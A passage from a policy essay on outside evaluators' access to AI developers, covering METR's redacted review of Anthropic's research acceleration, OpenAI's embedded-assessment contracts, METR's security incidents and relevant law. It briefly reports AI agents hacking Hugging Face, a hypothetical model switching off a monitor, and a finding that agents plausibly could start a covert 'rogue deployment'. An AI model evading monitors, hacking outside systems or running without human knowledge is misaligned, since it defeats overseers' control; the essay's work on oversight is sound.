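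METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on the same day as the main study, agreed that catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had on 15 July were low, but said the models had plausibly crossed the company's early-warning threshold by then. Cotra went further and concluded from METR's findings that Anthropic had already crossed it. In a securities filing that week, Anthropic had written that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

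These positions differ partly because the threshold is open to interpretation. According to Cotra's summary of the version in force since July 2026, progress has to be twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI has to be a plausible explanation. METR's baseline was a 19-month average that may have included a slow period, so twice that average could be less than twice the fastest earlier rate. It is also unclear whether AI has to account for the whole doubling or only most of it. If it has to account for all of it, METR's estimates put AI's contribution at 1.7 or 1.8, just short of 2. An auditor would want both points settled in the standard before the work began.

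METR's comparison of the two versions made Anthropic's public statement look less than candid. Anthropic could have deleted the comparison but did not, which is some evidence that it used its redaction right to protect technical secrets rather than its reputation.

### What the redactions removed

Anthropic could remove any non-public information from both documents. It let METR publish its highest-level conclusions about risk, but cut most of the evidence METR found most informative for those conclusions. METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended significantly on the redacted material. It used this right to publish a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. The redacted evidence included key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR noted that some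 redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they concealed.

The table at least shows readers how incomplete the public case is. Without it, they might have assumed that METR based its conclusion mainly on the index, with its range of 1.1 to 2.9, and dismissed the study as weak. Or they might have thought that the case was strong and that the published graphs were all of it.

Anthropic said the redactions were meant to avoid helping other developers speed up. It had given a similar reason for secrecy in October, when it announced METR's new employee-like access. It wrote then that some information could help malicious actors and that compute and training details were commercially sensitive, but did not say which risk applied to which records. METR recorded Anthropic's reason without endorsing it, and wrote that the public had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be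 ideal".

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder responsible for carrying out its scaling policy, replied on X, agreeing with many of METR's conclusions. McCandlish wrote that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, but that "it's hard to say exactly how much". McCandlish conceded that the redactions would make METR's work harder for outsiders to verify, but defended them, saying the details had commercial value and might help rival labs speed up.

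This is a reasonable defence of hiding a method that rivals could copy, but less obviously of hiding every number it produced. A statistical agency, for example, might have published a rounded range for progress in algorithms. Outsiders cannot judge whether that would have been safe here, because they do not know what someone could infer from the numbers.

The loss matters more because the hidden evidence did not point clearly in one direction. Much of it had several plausible interpretations, according to METR, and researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to put it together. An accountant can reliably report how much cash is in a safe without showing anyone the cash, but METR had to weigh ambiguous evidence, and another competent team might have weighed it differently.

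The problem is greatest for METR's view of future progress. METR saw no clear bottleneck in algorithms, compute or data that would stop progress from accelerating further over the next twelve months. This may be the finding with the most serious consequences, yet Anthropic redacted the analysis behind it. METR said that its view of the bottlenecks had changed several times during the study and that it might be missing some, so other experts have good reason to want to see the analysis.

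### How much weight readers gave it

Forecasters nevertheless relied heavily on the study. Lifland and colleagues at the AI Futures Project called it the biggest single influence on their new forecasts. Until then, the group member who expected the fastest progress had given a 50% chance that AI would be able to replace a company's human AI researchers before 2029. Now all of them expected this in 2027, unless developers deliberately slowed down. Even their most aggressive earlier model had put the probability of a 1.7-times speed-up from AI by November 2026 below 4%.

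Mowshowitz changed his forecasts only slightly, because Anthropic's public documents and statements by people inside AI companies had already convinced him. He noted that METR's team had not expected to find substantial acceleration. This makes the conclusion somewhat more credible, since it went against the team's expectations.

Lifland and colleagues made their forecast conditional on METR being right, but neither they nor anyone else working from the public text could test that condition. The PCAOB's inspectors can examine an audit firm's working papers, but no law gives a second body the right to examine what METR saw. Mowshowitz proposed that Congress subpoena the full report, an idea he credits to the journalist Kelsey Piper. Anthropic's redaction right would not bind Congress, but legislators would need their own experts to interpret evidence that left the researchers at both METR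 and Anthropic unsure.

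## Contracts and laws for outside evaluators at AI developers

METR studied research speed at Anthropic under one of several agreements that AI developers signed with outside evaluators in 2026. Terms differed even at a single company. In June, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol under a standard non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the write-up. That summer, two METR employees and a contractor spent six days at OpenAI's offices investigating how the company's AI agents had hacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for other developers. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) says that OpenAI cut nothing important to the conclusions except where the text notes it.

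### What the agreements allow

METR's pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI ran from 16 February to 16 March 2026. Each company let METR use its most capable internal models and read their raw chains of thought, the text in which a model reasons before it answers. METR wrote a private report for each company, and the company decided which non-public information METR could disclose. METR then wrote the public report. The companies received a draft a week before publication, and METR made minor edits after their comments, but they had no right to approve the text.

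However, a company could leave the pilot without public notice at any time before it approved disclosures. Readers know about the four companies that stayed, but they can't tell whether a fifth joined and left. A company with poor results would have had the most reason to leave, so this option could make the industry look safer than it is.

METR acknowledged other compromises. It noted redactions only if it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions. It also set a fairly high bar for contesting them, partly because it needs good working relationships with the companies. And it left out some unflattering claims that it considered neither solid nor very relevant.

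Under an October 2026 arrangement, Anthropic gives six METR staff access similar to an employee's. It cannot veto their conclusions and can redact only information in set categories, whereas in the study of research speed it could remove anything non-public. But Anthropic has called compute and training details commercially sensitive, so the set categories may still include the figures outsiders most want.

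OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four organisations on 16 November:

- **Apollo Research**, which studies whether AI models secretly work against their developers, is sending six people for four months. They will test four claims: that training did not encourage models to subvert safeguards, that tough tests do not bring out such behaviour, that models have not attempted it in internal use, and that their reasoning would give them away.
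- **METR** will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward. It has also preliminarily agreed to test the systems that monitor OpenAI's models.
- **Transluce**, a nonprofit research lab, will spend six weeks from early December reviewing OpenAI's own tests for problems such as deception and manipulation.
- **Goodfire**, a company that analyses the internal workings of AI models, will help to monitor and debug training runs.

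Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, though it will publish some. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) compares this to contract work and cites a news report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion but was turned down.

None of the four assignments is to measure how much AI speeds up OpenAI's research. METR recommends that developers allow assessments of three things: their models' alignment, whether AI agents could get away with serious harm, and how much AI speeds up AI research. Its two planned assessments at OpenAI cover the first two.

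Apollo and Transluce have described their terms with OpenAI in the most detail, so the table uses theirs.

| Term | Four companies and METR, February to March | Anthropic and METR, October | OpenAI with Apollo and Transluce, November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope of access | Most capable internal models, and information on their abilities, use, monitoring and pace of progress | Employee-like access for six people | Selected models, training records, tests and monitoring data |
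| Who may refuse requests | Each company, at the least by leaving | Anthropic, which can revoke the access | OpenAI; Transluce will report which of its requests OpenAI declined |
| Redaction rights | A company could remove or anonymise its non-public information | Anthropic may redact set categories | OpenAI may request cuts of confidential information |
| Control of conclusions | METR; no company could veto the public report | METR; Anthropic has no veto | The evaluators, but Transluce may not publish results on internal-only models |
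| Payment | None | None; METR takes no pay for assessments | Transluce takes none; OpenAI covers its computing costs and equipment |
| Right to leave | A company could withdraw silently before it approved disclosures | Anthropic can end the access | Fixed terms of four months for Apollo and six weeks for Transluce |

The clearest difference is in scope. In *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce rejects the description "employee-like", which OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had used in his promise in September. Transluce and OpenAI plan to follow the pilot with a broader assessment in early 2027 but have not settled the details.

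### Whether OpenAI can hide a bad result

Accounts of OpenAI's terms differ on whether it may withhold unfavourable evidence. According to Apollo, as quoted by Mowshowitz, OpenAI may ask for confidential information to be removed, including the evidence behind a conclusion, "but not simply because a finding is unfavorable". OpenAI can therefore still ask to remove unfavourable evidence if it is also confidential.

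If Apollo found that a model had switched off a monitor in three of 1,000 internal tasks, OpenAI could not object to the finding merely because it looked bad. But it could ask Apollo to remove the transcripts, and perhaps the number of cases, by arguing that they showed how the monitor worked. Readers might then learn that a model had evaded monitoring but be unable to judge how often or how skilfully.

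Apollo is allowed to explain how the cuts affect its conclusions. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) calls this kind of permission "meta-transparency" and describes it as an essential part of the deal. With that explanation, readers can discount a conclusion whose evidence was cut, but they still can't check it.

Transluce faces a stricter limit. It will test at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it may not publish any results about such models, even if it found that one was far more deceptive than the released models.

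The complete findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which is above the company's management. Transluce can take disputes over access or redactions to OpenAI's executives and then to the committee, or raise concerns with the committee directly. The committee is a weaker check than a regulator would be because it belongs to the foundation that controls OpenAI.

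Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that OpenAI's seven principles for outside assessors also include time to fix problems before publication. This is sensible for a security hole, because attackers could use it as soon as they read the report. But there is nothing to fix in a measurement of research speed, and a long delay would make the figure less useful in a fast-moving field.

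Before the agreement, Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warned that embedded evaluations may not "amount to much" if evaluators lack access or resources, or if developers give their findings little weight. On 4 December, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported that, according to Apollo, OpenAI had narrowed the pilot, which might leave Apollo unable to determine whether the models can act against users.

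### Talking to employees

Much of what an outsider needs to know about a company is not in its files. A researcher at the company might know, for example, that a monitor often crashes and nobody records the failures. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, argued in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that employees help evaluators find their blind spots. Von Arx said that only two of the four organisations seemed to have permission to talk to staff, and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages.

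Apollo may speak to employees whom OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches the team, Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. Employees therefore can't raise a concern through Apollo without managers knowing. Bank examiners, by contrast, can question a bank's staff under oath.

Apollo would also find it hard to publish what an approved employee says, because it may use a statement only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If a researcher mentioned that a monitor had been off for a week, Apollo would need OpenAI's confirmation or something like a log that showed the gap. Some rule of this kind is reasonable, because employees can be mistaken or repeat rumours. But if the statement is true and there is no record of what it describes, OpenAI can keep Apollo from using it by declining to confirm it. Apollo could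 then report only that OpenAI had declined to attest, and how this limited its conclusions.

OpenAI told NPR that no standards exist yet for this kind of work and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It also said assessors can ask to speak to other employees. Lama Ahmad, who leads the work at OpenAI, said the assessors were getting deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models. Mowshowitz welcomed the choice of evaluators and noted that nobody had forced OpenAI to admit them, but he thought the terms did not meet Altman's promise. Some former OpenAI safety researchers called the conditions unacceptable.

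The rules on conversations came just over five weeks after a dispute about such conversations. On 9 October OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". According to the Associated Press, OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three broke its policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The researchers disputed this and accused OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said that the company had objected to how he communicated with METR, and that talking to METR was part of his job. In a letter, the three said they feared that the way OpenAI communicated about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety.

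The two accounts may be partly compatible, since a company can want its staff to talk to an evaluator and still object to how they share a particular document. Outsiders would need to know what information was at issue to judge whether OpenAI's response was fair. Whoever is right, OpenAI's remaining staff have reason to be more careful with evaluators, even in conversations the company has approved.

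### How METR guards developers' secrets

METR sorts information into six confidentiality levels, from public to restricted to the people on one project. The level appears as a prefix on documents and Slack channels, so staff don't have to remember it. Each unreleased model gets an animal codename such as "playful-panda", which staff use even when everyone in the conversation knows which model it is. Only the researchers evaluating a model can see its output, and they work on a secret copy of METR's code. These rules should limit what one careless researcher can expose to a small part of what METR knows.

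New METR employees practice handling difficult questions in one-to-one training. METR's policy also warns them about less obvious ways they could reveal confidential information. For example, confirming that METR does not have access to one model may help a listener work out which model it does have, and betting on a public prediction market can reveal inside knowledge.

Under METR's policy, staff should base their comments about AI developers only on public information. This reassures developers but disadvantages relying parties. A METR researcher who knows from private data that a company's public statement is misleading can't say so unless the agreement with that company allows it.

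METR described these measures in February 2026. In March, attackers stole an API key, a password that lets software use an AI model. According to METR (2026), a researcher without access to sensitive data had set up AI agents on a personal cloud server. The server was supposed to require a Google login, but a flaw in the AI-written app silently disabled it. The attackers asked an agent for its key and used about $600,000 worth of public model access over three weeks.

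METR was slow to notice because its own evaluations use models heavily and often produce strange error messages. It also wasn't paying for the usage, so it received no bill. METR limits each person's access, so the key did not work for unreleased models, which contained the damage.

That protection partly failed in May. Hackers who may have been looking for access to advanced models were probing METR's public systems and trying to trick its staff into giving up passwords. At the time, a bug in METR's public viewer for test transcripts let outsiders read unpublished data. The database was meant to contain nothing sensitive, but somebody had accidentally included output from sensitive models. An independent security researcher found and reported the bug. The hackers had tried the same part of the system in passing, but METR found no sign that they had discovered the bug or reached any private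 data.

METR and its security consultant concluded that neither incident exposed sensitive information. METR has since hired a security lead, moved its public applications onto separate systems and tightened its rules on personal servers. It also holds a SOC 2 Type I certification, which means an outside accountant found its security controls suitably designed on a particular date. A Type I audit does not test how well the controls work over time.

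An evaluator who sold a developer's secrets could be sued and could go to prison for up to ten years under the federal law on trade secret theft. That law has no special provision for evaluators, whereas the Census Bureau's staff and researchers swear an oath backed by a specific criminal penalty. A 2016 federal law protects people who disclose a trade secret in confidence to a government official solely to report a suspected violation of the law. It would not clearly protect an evaluator who reported something dangerous but legal, such as research progressing faster than a company had admitted.

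### METR's money and social ties

Gyges objects to Anthropic's power to end METR's access, and also questions METR's staffing and its social ties to Anthropic. AI safety is a small field, and such connections go back to METR's beginnings. METR started inside the Alignment Research Center, which received about $1.5 million in 2022 from the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei.

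METR's funding rules are stricter than those of financial auditors, whose clients pay them. METR relies on donations from foundations and individuals, with support from Britain's AI Security Institute and a small contract with the European AI Office. It accepts no money from AI companies and no donations from employees of the leading developers. It also has a conflict-of-interest policy and promises to disclose any conflict it can't remove.

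METR does accept large amounts of free model use, enough that someone could use $600,000 worth of stolen credits in three weeks before METR realised that the usage wasn't its own. If a developer withdrew this support, METR's research would become much more expensive, though METR could still pay to test public models.

Permission is probably a bigger constraint than money. METR lists 15 reports on the capabilities of particular models, and 12 of them involved the developer. The other three cover publicly downloadable models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba. METR can't examine unreleased models, staffing records or compute records without the developer's consent.

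No funding rule can prevent friendships, and people who understand advanced AI research often have friends at the companies that do it. METR has criticised Anthropic despite having ties to it. It faulted a staff survey and showed that the company's public statement on research speed conveyed less than its private estimate. These examples count against the suspicion that METR simply protects Anthropic. But METR admits that its working relationships influence which redactions it contests, so readers can't assume that it publishes every criticism it could.

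After METR's early tests of GPT-4 and Claude, some people took it for an auditor. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* explained that METR had not claimed to audit anything or "to be providing meaningful oversight or accountability", and described the tests as informal pilots. METR's access has grown considerably since then, but it is still not an auditor in the strict sense.

### Which laws give a right of access

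The European Union's AI Act gives such a right to a public authority, the European Commission. The Commission can demand documents from companies that offer general-purpose AI models in the EU. If the documents aren't enough to judge whether a company is complying, or if the Commission suspects a serious risk, it can evaluate the model. It may require access through the model's programming interface or to its source code, and it may appoint independent experts to do the work, who would not need the developer's invitation.

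Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine companies that refuse. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can also restrict a model's sale.

The Act protects the data holder too. Officials and appointed experts must keep trade secrets and source code confidential. They may ask only for data they strictly need, must store it securely, and must delete it when they no longer need it. Developers must document the compute used to train a model, so the Commission can obtain at least one of the figures needed to study research speed.

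The Act does not apply to research, testing or development of a model before it goes on the market, so lawyers can argue that the Commission has no right to examine a model that a developer uses only to speed up its own work. The companies that signed the EU's voluntary Code of Practice also promised to have independent evaluators test their riskiest models, but they choose the evaluators themselves. The promise has exceptions for models similar to ones already shown to be safe and for cases where no qualified evaluator is available.

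California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework that covers their use of outside evaluators, and to report how far such evaluators were involved with each new model. It gives evaluators no right of access to developers, so a developer could comply by saying that it used none. Developers must also send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. Serious violations can carry penalties of up to $1 million each, and only the state's attorney general can sue.

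SB 53 lets a developer remove trade secrets and security-sensitive details from the documents it has to publish. The developer must describe what kind of information it cut and why, as far as it safely can, and keep the full version for five years. The rule doesn't cover reports by evaluators such as METR, whose right to describe redactions depends on each contract.

The same law forbids developers to punish certain safety employees for reporting a serious danger to the attorney general, a federal authority or a responsible colleague. That list does not include outside evaluators, so an employee who tells METR about a danger would have to rely on other laws or the developer's own rules for protection.

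New York's RAISE Act is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. Like SB 53, it relies mainly on published safety plans and reports of incidents.

Even a government's own experts can depend on a company's cooperation. Britain's AI Security Institute found a problem with the safeguards on OpenAI's GPT-5.5 but could not properly test whether the final version had fixed it, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026). OpenAI said its own testing had confirmed the fix, but the public had no independent confirmation.

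AI companies made a pledge on outside evaluators in the White House Accord, but the accord does not give any evaluator a right of access. OpenAI presents its November agreements as fulfilling its commitments under the accord, and Mowshowitz finds this plausible. The agreements fell short of the employee-like access Altman had promised two months earlier, and the evaluators had no way to hold OpenAI to that promise.

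#### Grading the assurance

A law or contract requiring an audit would also have to specify how thorough the audit should be. Brundage and colleagues proposed four "AI Assurance Levels" for this in January 2026. At level 1, an auditor examines a system for a limited period and relies considerably on what the company supplies. Higher levels require more access and rely less on the company's statements. At level 4, verification is continuous and should work even if the company tries to deceive the auditor. Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 as a baseline for frontier AI developers and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced of them.

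The levels would help readers compare reports that are worded with equal confidence. A six-week review in which OpenAI decides on requests for more access can't justify the same confidence as years of continuous checks. Transluce plans to describe its working conditions using AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum. This description would give readers some of the information they need to compare reports.

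Neither standard by itself gives an evaluator access. A legislature could require a particular assurance level, as could a customer or insurer before doing business with a developer. Until one of them does, a developer that finds level 2 too intrusive can choose level 1 or decline to be audited.

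## Which features made the intermediaries credible, and which transfer to AI

Outside evaluators at AI companies depend on voluntary agreements, as do the holders of airline safety data. The other older kinds of intermediary all have stronger legal backing.

| Intermediary | Who appoints and pays? | Basis of access | Outside evidence | Penalty for a leak | What it may publish | If the data holder refuses |
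|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear inspectors | Member states pay; the inspected state may reject individual inspectors | Treaty | Swipe samples, satellite images, other governments' tips | Discipline or dismissal | Conclusions about states; little of the evidence | The board can go to the UN Security Council |
| Research data centers | Government | Statute | Tax records | Up to five years in prison | Group results that pass disclosure review | Small fines |
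| Financial auditors | The company pays; directors independent of its managers appoint | A legal duty to have an audit, plus a contract | Replies from banks and customers | Lawsuit, loss of licence | The auditor's own opinion | No clean opinion, which threatens the stock listing |
| Bank examiners | Government, largely from bank fees | Statute | Other banks' records, market prices | Up to a year in prison | Formal orders; ratings stay secret | Orders against the bank, prosecution |
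| Airline data holders | The FAA pays | Voluntary agreements | Radar and weather data | Mainly breach of agreement | Anonymised reports (NASA); pooled results for members (MITRE) | Nothing for airlines; pilots who don't report lose protection |
| AI evaluators | The developer chooses; donors usually pay | Contract | Evaluators' own tests of some models | Lawsuit, prison for trade secret theft | Their conclusions, usually after the developer's redactions | Usually nothing; Transluce will report refusals |

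Bank examiners have some of the strongest answers in the table, but Silicon Valley Bank still failed under their supervision. None of the intermediaries in the table has a set of features that guarantees success. The evidence for single features is also thin. Only the Gujarat experiment compared two systems using random assignment, and it tested several changes together. The verdicts below are therefore judgements based on case histories.

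### A legal right of access transfers

A bank can't dismiss its examiners, but Anthropic can end METR's access. This difference should matter most when the results are bad, though voluntary access has produced some unwelcome findings. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) summarises its pilot with four developers, all of which could have left before publication. The pilot concluded that AI agents inside the companies plausibly had both the ability and the motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", in which agents run on their own without people knowing.

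But a contract binds only the developers who sign it. Brundage and colleagues warn that responsible companies may then bear the cost of audits while the public remains exposed to risks from the least responsible ones. By contrast, the EU's Digital Services Act already requires very large online platforms to undergo audits that cover their source code and all relevant data, according to Tlaie and Farrell (2025) in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*.

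Iran kept inspectors out despite a treaty duty to admit them, so a legal right to inspect does not guarantee access. AI companies are easier to compel because courts and regulators can fine them. A useful law would also have to cover models that a developer never releases, which the EU's AI Act arguably does not.

### Independent payment and appointment transfer with changes

The best evidence for any of these features comes from Gujarat, where false readings fell sharply when plants neither chose nor paid their auditors. However, government funding does not guarantee neutrality, and the PCAOB depends on the SEC for its budget, as ASIAS does on the FAA.

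Copying Gujarat directly would be difficult because there are few AI developers. Brundage and colleagues note that in other fields, an audit firm's independence is commonly considered at risk when one client supplies more than 10% or 15% of its fees. A specialist firm with equal fees from every client would need at least seven clients to stay within the 15% limit and ten to stay within the 10% limit. The frontier AI industry could hardly support one such firm, let alone several competing ones.

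A levy on all developers would avoid the problem if an outside administrator collected it and chose the evaluators. Brundage and colleagues list this among several options, and give particular attention to payment by insurers, who want to know the risks they cover. But a developer's misstatement of its research speed doesn't lead to insurance claims, so a levy seems better suited to this job. The levy would also have to cover model use, which METR now gets free for its research and engineering as well as its evaluations.

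The administrator should also decide who counts as independent. Anthropic says its evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company or depend on it financially. It has nonetheless chosen the consulting firm Accenture as an evaluator, and the two companies have a partnership to sell Claude-based services to Accenture's clients.

### Penalties for leaks transfer

Congress could create a criminal offence for evaluators who leak, modelled on the one that covers sworn census researchers. It would cost little and would reassure developers, provided that it exempted evaluators who tell a regulator that a developer's claim is false. Brundage and colleagues would add contractual liability and professional sanctions, but evaluators have no accreditation yet, so it can't be withdrawn as a sanction.

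Penalties do not stop accidental leaks, and they fail to deter some deliberate ones, as the leaks to KPMG and Goldman Sachs showed. METR (2026) described its own two security incidents as near-misses, and neither involved a dishonest employee. Developers will therefore still want limits on what evaluators can see and copy.

### Evidence from outsiders transfers with changes

Krawec argues that the IAEA works because it checks evidence from separate sources against each other. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) gave up much of that protection with the Boeing 737 MAX, whose two crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people. Brundage and colleagues recount that the FAA had delegated so much authority that Boeing certified 96% of the aircraft's parts itself. The Boeing employees who did this were supposed to represent the FAA, but in internal surveys 39% perceived undue pressure from managers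 and 29% feared consequences if they reported safety concerns.

For AI, outsiders already hold much of the evidence on compute. Chip sellers have invoices and utilities have meter readings, and Krawec suggests that data center operators could supply hardware inventories. An evaluator would have to get these records directly from their source, which EY reportedly failed to do at Wirecard. Google is a harder case because it designs its own AI chips and runs its own data centers, so much of the evidence that would otherwise come from suppliers would come from Google itself.

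Suppliers also can't tell an evaluator what the chips were doing. To find out, the evaluator needs compute accounting, which means tracking the use of computing power to confirm that it matches the developer's description. Brundage and colleagues consider this technically difficult and expect less thorough audits to take developers' claims about compute use on trust. For the most thorough audits, they suggest rewarding employees who reveal compute missing from the records. There may be no outside evidence of how much AI contributed to a research idea.

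### An agreed standard does not transfer yet

AI research acceleration still has no equivalent of accounting standards, and the accounting rules are no help in writing one.

A standard also gives the data holder a target. Gujarat's auditors reported that most plants were just under the legal limit for fine particles, though few were. If exceeding a factor of two has serious consequences for an AI developer, outsiders should expect many estimates just below two.

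Until there is a standard, developers could define their own measures in advance. Brundage and colleagues point out that an auditor can check a company against its own policies, and recommend that evaluators register their questions, measures and criteria before they see any results. For research speed, this would mean fixing the benchmarks, the baseline period and the list of models before anyone calculates the result. Someone else should also be able to repeat the calculation. Irene Solaiman, policy chief at Hugging Face, said evaluators need expertise and repeatable tests as well as access, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

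### Oversight of the intermediary transfers with changes

The PCAOB inspects financial audits, but no one has a similar right to inspect METR's study of Anthropic. Brundage and colleagues would require an oversight body to receive unredacted reports and inspect the audit. They would require this only at the third of their four assurance levels, which is not yet feasible.

A simpler version could start much sooner. A second evaluator, chosen by neither METR nor Anthropic, could read the unredacted report and the evidence behind it, then publish whether it agrees. Anthropic would need to trust a few more people with its secrets, but readers would learn whether a competent outsider reaches the same conclusion from ambiguous evidence.

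Overseers also make mistakes, especially when they review their own work, as some Federal Reserve staff did in the case of Silicon Valley Bank. Anyone who checks an evaluator's work should have had no role in it.

Some oversight doesn't require access to confidential information. For example, Gyges proposes that METR hire an accounting firm to publicly review its conflicts of interest. METR already discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research center that hosts some of those employees. An accountant could say which of these ties would disqualify a financial auditor.

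### A defined consequence of refusal transfers with changes

Inspectors gained access to Chinese auditors' papers because there was a known deadline for removal from US stock exchanges, whereas a vaguer threat did not change Iran's behavior. AI developers want government contracts, insurance and investment, so governments, insurers and investors could make these conditional on an audit. Brundage and colleagues recommend starting with government purchasing. Krawec writes that warnings of new legislation may persuade companies to disclose more.

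Evaluators can respond to refused access without waiting for a law. Brundage and colleagues want AI auditors to draw "adverse inferences", as financial auditors do, if a company refuses access without adequate justification, and they want disputes to go to arbitration.

How much an evaluator should infer from withheld records depends on the claim. If a developer says its research has sped up by less than a factor of two but withholds its compute records, an evaluator could fairly call the claim unsupported. It should be slower to conclude that the true figure is above two, because the developer might only be protecting a secret. Even calling the claim unsupported would improve on METR's four-company pilot, which a developer could leave without anyone hearing of it.

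### No unit for research speed

A dollar of revenue is the same size whether a company is earning its first million or its last. A point on an index of AI capability may not be. Suppose a developer's best model scores 100 at the start, 110 a year later and 130 the year after that. The gain rises from 10 points to 20, so progress appears to have doubled. But if a point above 110 represents only three-quarters as much improvement as a point below it, the second year's gain is worth 15 of the earlier points, and progress is only 1.5 times as fast. If a higher point represents one and a half times as much, progress is three times as fast. In general:

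adjusted acceleration = measured acceleration × (value of a point now ÷ value of a point before)

The scores alone don't determine the ratio in brackets, which is largely why METR's estimate varied so widely with its assumption about task difficulty.

A second gap concerns AI's share of the gain. Lorica asks what should count as AI-driven self-improvement. If a person has an idea, AI writes the code and the company buys extra chips to test it, all three contribute to the result, and nobody can observe what the company would have achieved without AI.

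Accountants settle similar questions, such as what a failing subsidiary is worth, by convention. They all follow the same rule, even if another would have been just as reasonable. Developers and evaluators could likewise agree on a set of benchmarks, the conditions for running them and a way to divide the credit. Their convention would go out of date much faster than an accounting rule, because models soon approach perfect scores on any fixed set of tests, and new tests change the scale.

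### Secrets that fit in a person's memory

The locked rooms and computers without drives that protect the Census Bureau's files would not stop an AI evaluator from remembering a training method and telling a rival about it. The method might take only two sentences to explain, and a rival with enough chips could try it within days. By contrast, a nuclear inspector who remembers the layout of an enrichment plant would still need a plant to enrich uranium.

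Employment contracts offer limited protection for confidential information. California, where many of the leading developers and METR are based, voids most agreements that bar people from working for a competitor. A federal statute could impose a waiting period before evaluators change jobs, as one does for senior bank examiners, but evaluators could still tell friends what they had learned.

Secrets are safest if the evaluator never learns them, and measuring research speed mainly requires quantities and dates. The evaluator has to know that a new algorithm cut the compute needed for a given result by 30%, but usually not how the algorithm works. The IAEA makes a similar compromise when it measures the material entering and leaving a commercially sensitive process. Quantities and dates wouldn't be enough for METR's forecast that nothing would clearly stop further acceleration, because judging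 a bottleneck requires some understanding of the methods.

Companies negotiating a merger use "clean teams", whose members may read the other side's secrets but take no part in decisions where the secrets would be useful. Brundage and colleagues suggest borrowing this practice, and also dividing an audit so that different people examine different parts. Dividing an audit makes it harder to combine many kinds of evidence, as METR did to reach its conclusion. Brundage and colleagues also mention using AI to summarise or analyse records that are too sensitive to share. Both sides would have to trust the AI, but the most capable systems come from the developer under examination or its rivals.

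Technical protection is at an early stage. The nonprofit OpenMined, working with Anthropic and Britain's AI Security Institute, has tested software that runs evaluations inside secure sections of AI chips, but so far only on small systems outside normal production. In March 2025, Tlaie and Farrell considered on-site visits to developers preferable but not yet feasible. By October 2026, METR staff were working at Anthropic's offices on Anthropic's equipment. Working on site makes copying harder, but it may also let a developer see which records its evaluators open. Brundage and colleagues warn against letting the company observe the tests.

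### A small pool of experts

Brundage and colleagues estimated in January 2026 that only a few hundred people worked full time at organisations dedicated to evaluating frontier AI safety. METR had between 21 and 50 staff, Apollo Research had 15 to 20, and Britain's AI Security Institute had more than 100 technical staff. METR had about 35 employees by September, and Gyges doubts that it could record what Anthropic's thousands of staff are doing, let alone check it.

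Many of the other qualified people have worked for the developers and own shares in them. Shares in a private company are hard to sell quickly, so a simple ban on owning them would exclude many of these people. Brundage and colleagues would apply the ban only to the lead auditor and require everyone else on the team to disclose their holdings. Where a long waiting period would exclude too many people, they would let recent employees do narrow technical tasks under someone else's direction.

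An evaluator's future jobs are harder to regulate than past ones. An evaluator who hopes to join Anthropic next year has a reason to be agreeable now, as a New York Fed examiner who hoped to join Goldman Sachs might have had. A strict ban on later employment at developers would discourage people from becoming evaluators, especially if the work pays much less than a developer would.

Funding should be the easier problem to solve. Brundage and colleagues roughly estimate that a basic audit costs $300,000 to $600,000, and that the most demanding kinds would cost several million dollars a year. A developer that spends billions on research compute could pay that many times over. Accountants can check payroll, and data center engineers can reconcile electricity use with hardware. This would leave the scarce AI researchers free to judge how much AI contributed.

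### Candour or enforcement

Functional separation gets firms to answer candidly by barring any use of their answers against them. An audit, however, is meant to produce findings that others can use, including against the audited company.

Suppose a researcher tells an outside body that AI agents launched a third of the company's experiments last month without human review. Under functional separation, this information goes into an industry average, and no regulator may act on it. In an audit, it could show that the company broke its own safety policy, so staff who expect an audit have a reason to claim that someone at least looked at the experiments.

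Reduced penalties are a partial compromise. Brundage and colleagues describe safe harbours in which organisations receive lighter punishment if they find a violation through an audit, disclose it promptly and correct it. NASA's reporting system offers pilots similar terms. Both protect people who report a breach of a known rule. They do less for a developer whose problem is a measured result, because no correction would bring a measured speed-up of 2.3 below a threshold of two.

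#### Separate bodies

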